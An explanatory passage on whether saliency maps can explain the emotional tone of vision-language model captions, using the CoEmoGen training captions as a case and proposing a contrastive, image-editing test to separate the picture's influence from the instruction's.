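Vision-language models generate text about a picture. Typically, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these along with the user's instruction and the text it has already generated. A saliency map over the picture covers only the first of these three inputs.

Yuan and colleagues trained CoEmoGen on captions written by a vision-language model. The model's instruction began "This image evokes a strong emotion of", followed by the emotion label, and then asked for visual details that expressed that emotion. This instruction could have led the model to write a mournful caption even if nothing in the picture was mournful, such as a picture of a car park.

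When Yuan and colleagues left the emotion out of the instruction, the image generator they trained on the resulting captions conveyed the intended emotion 75.29 percent of the time instead of 80.15. So the instruction changed the captions in a way that affected the generator's images, although the researchers didn't rate the captions' tone. They also discarded the worst-matching fifth of the captions in each category, based on how well each caption fit its picture. This can remove invented objects, but it doesn't show whether a sad word came from the picture or the instruction.

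Neither EmoGen nor CoEmoGen tests whether a saliency map over a picture finds the cause of emotional wording, and the object-finding tests can't show this either. A method that is good at finding objects will highlight the chair for both "An empty chair waits in a silent kitchen" and "A wooden chair stands in a tidy kitchen," because both captions mention it. To explain the tone, a map has to show what made the model prefer the sad caption to the neutral one, which requires a contrastive score.

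If such a map highlighted the chair, a researcher could check it by editing the picture. One version would replace the chair with a potted plant. A control version would keep the chair and replace an object of similar size that the map did not highlight, such as a bin. The model would write many captions for each version, with and without an instruction that names an emotion, and people would rate how sad the captions are.

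If removing the chair made the captions less sad but removing the bin did not, the map would have correctly identified a cause of the sad tone. No map of the picture could have explained the tone if the captions stayed sad whenever the instruction asked for sadness, regardless of what was in the kitchen.
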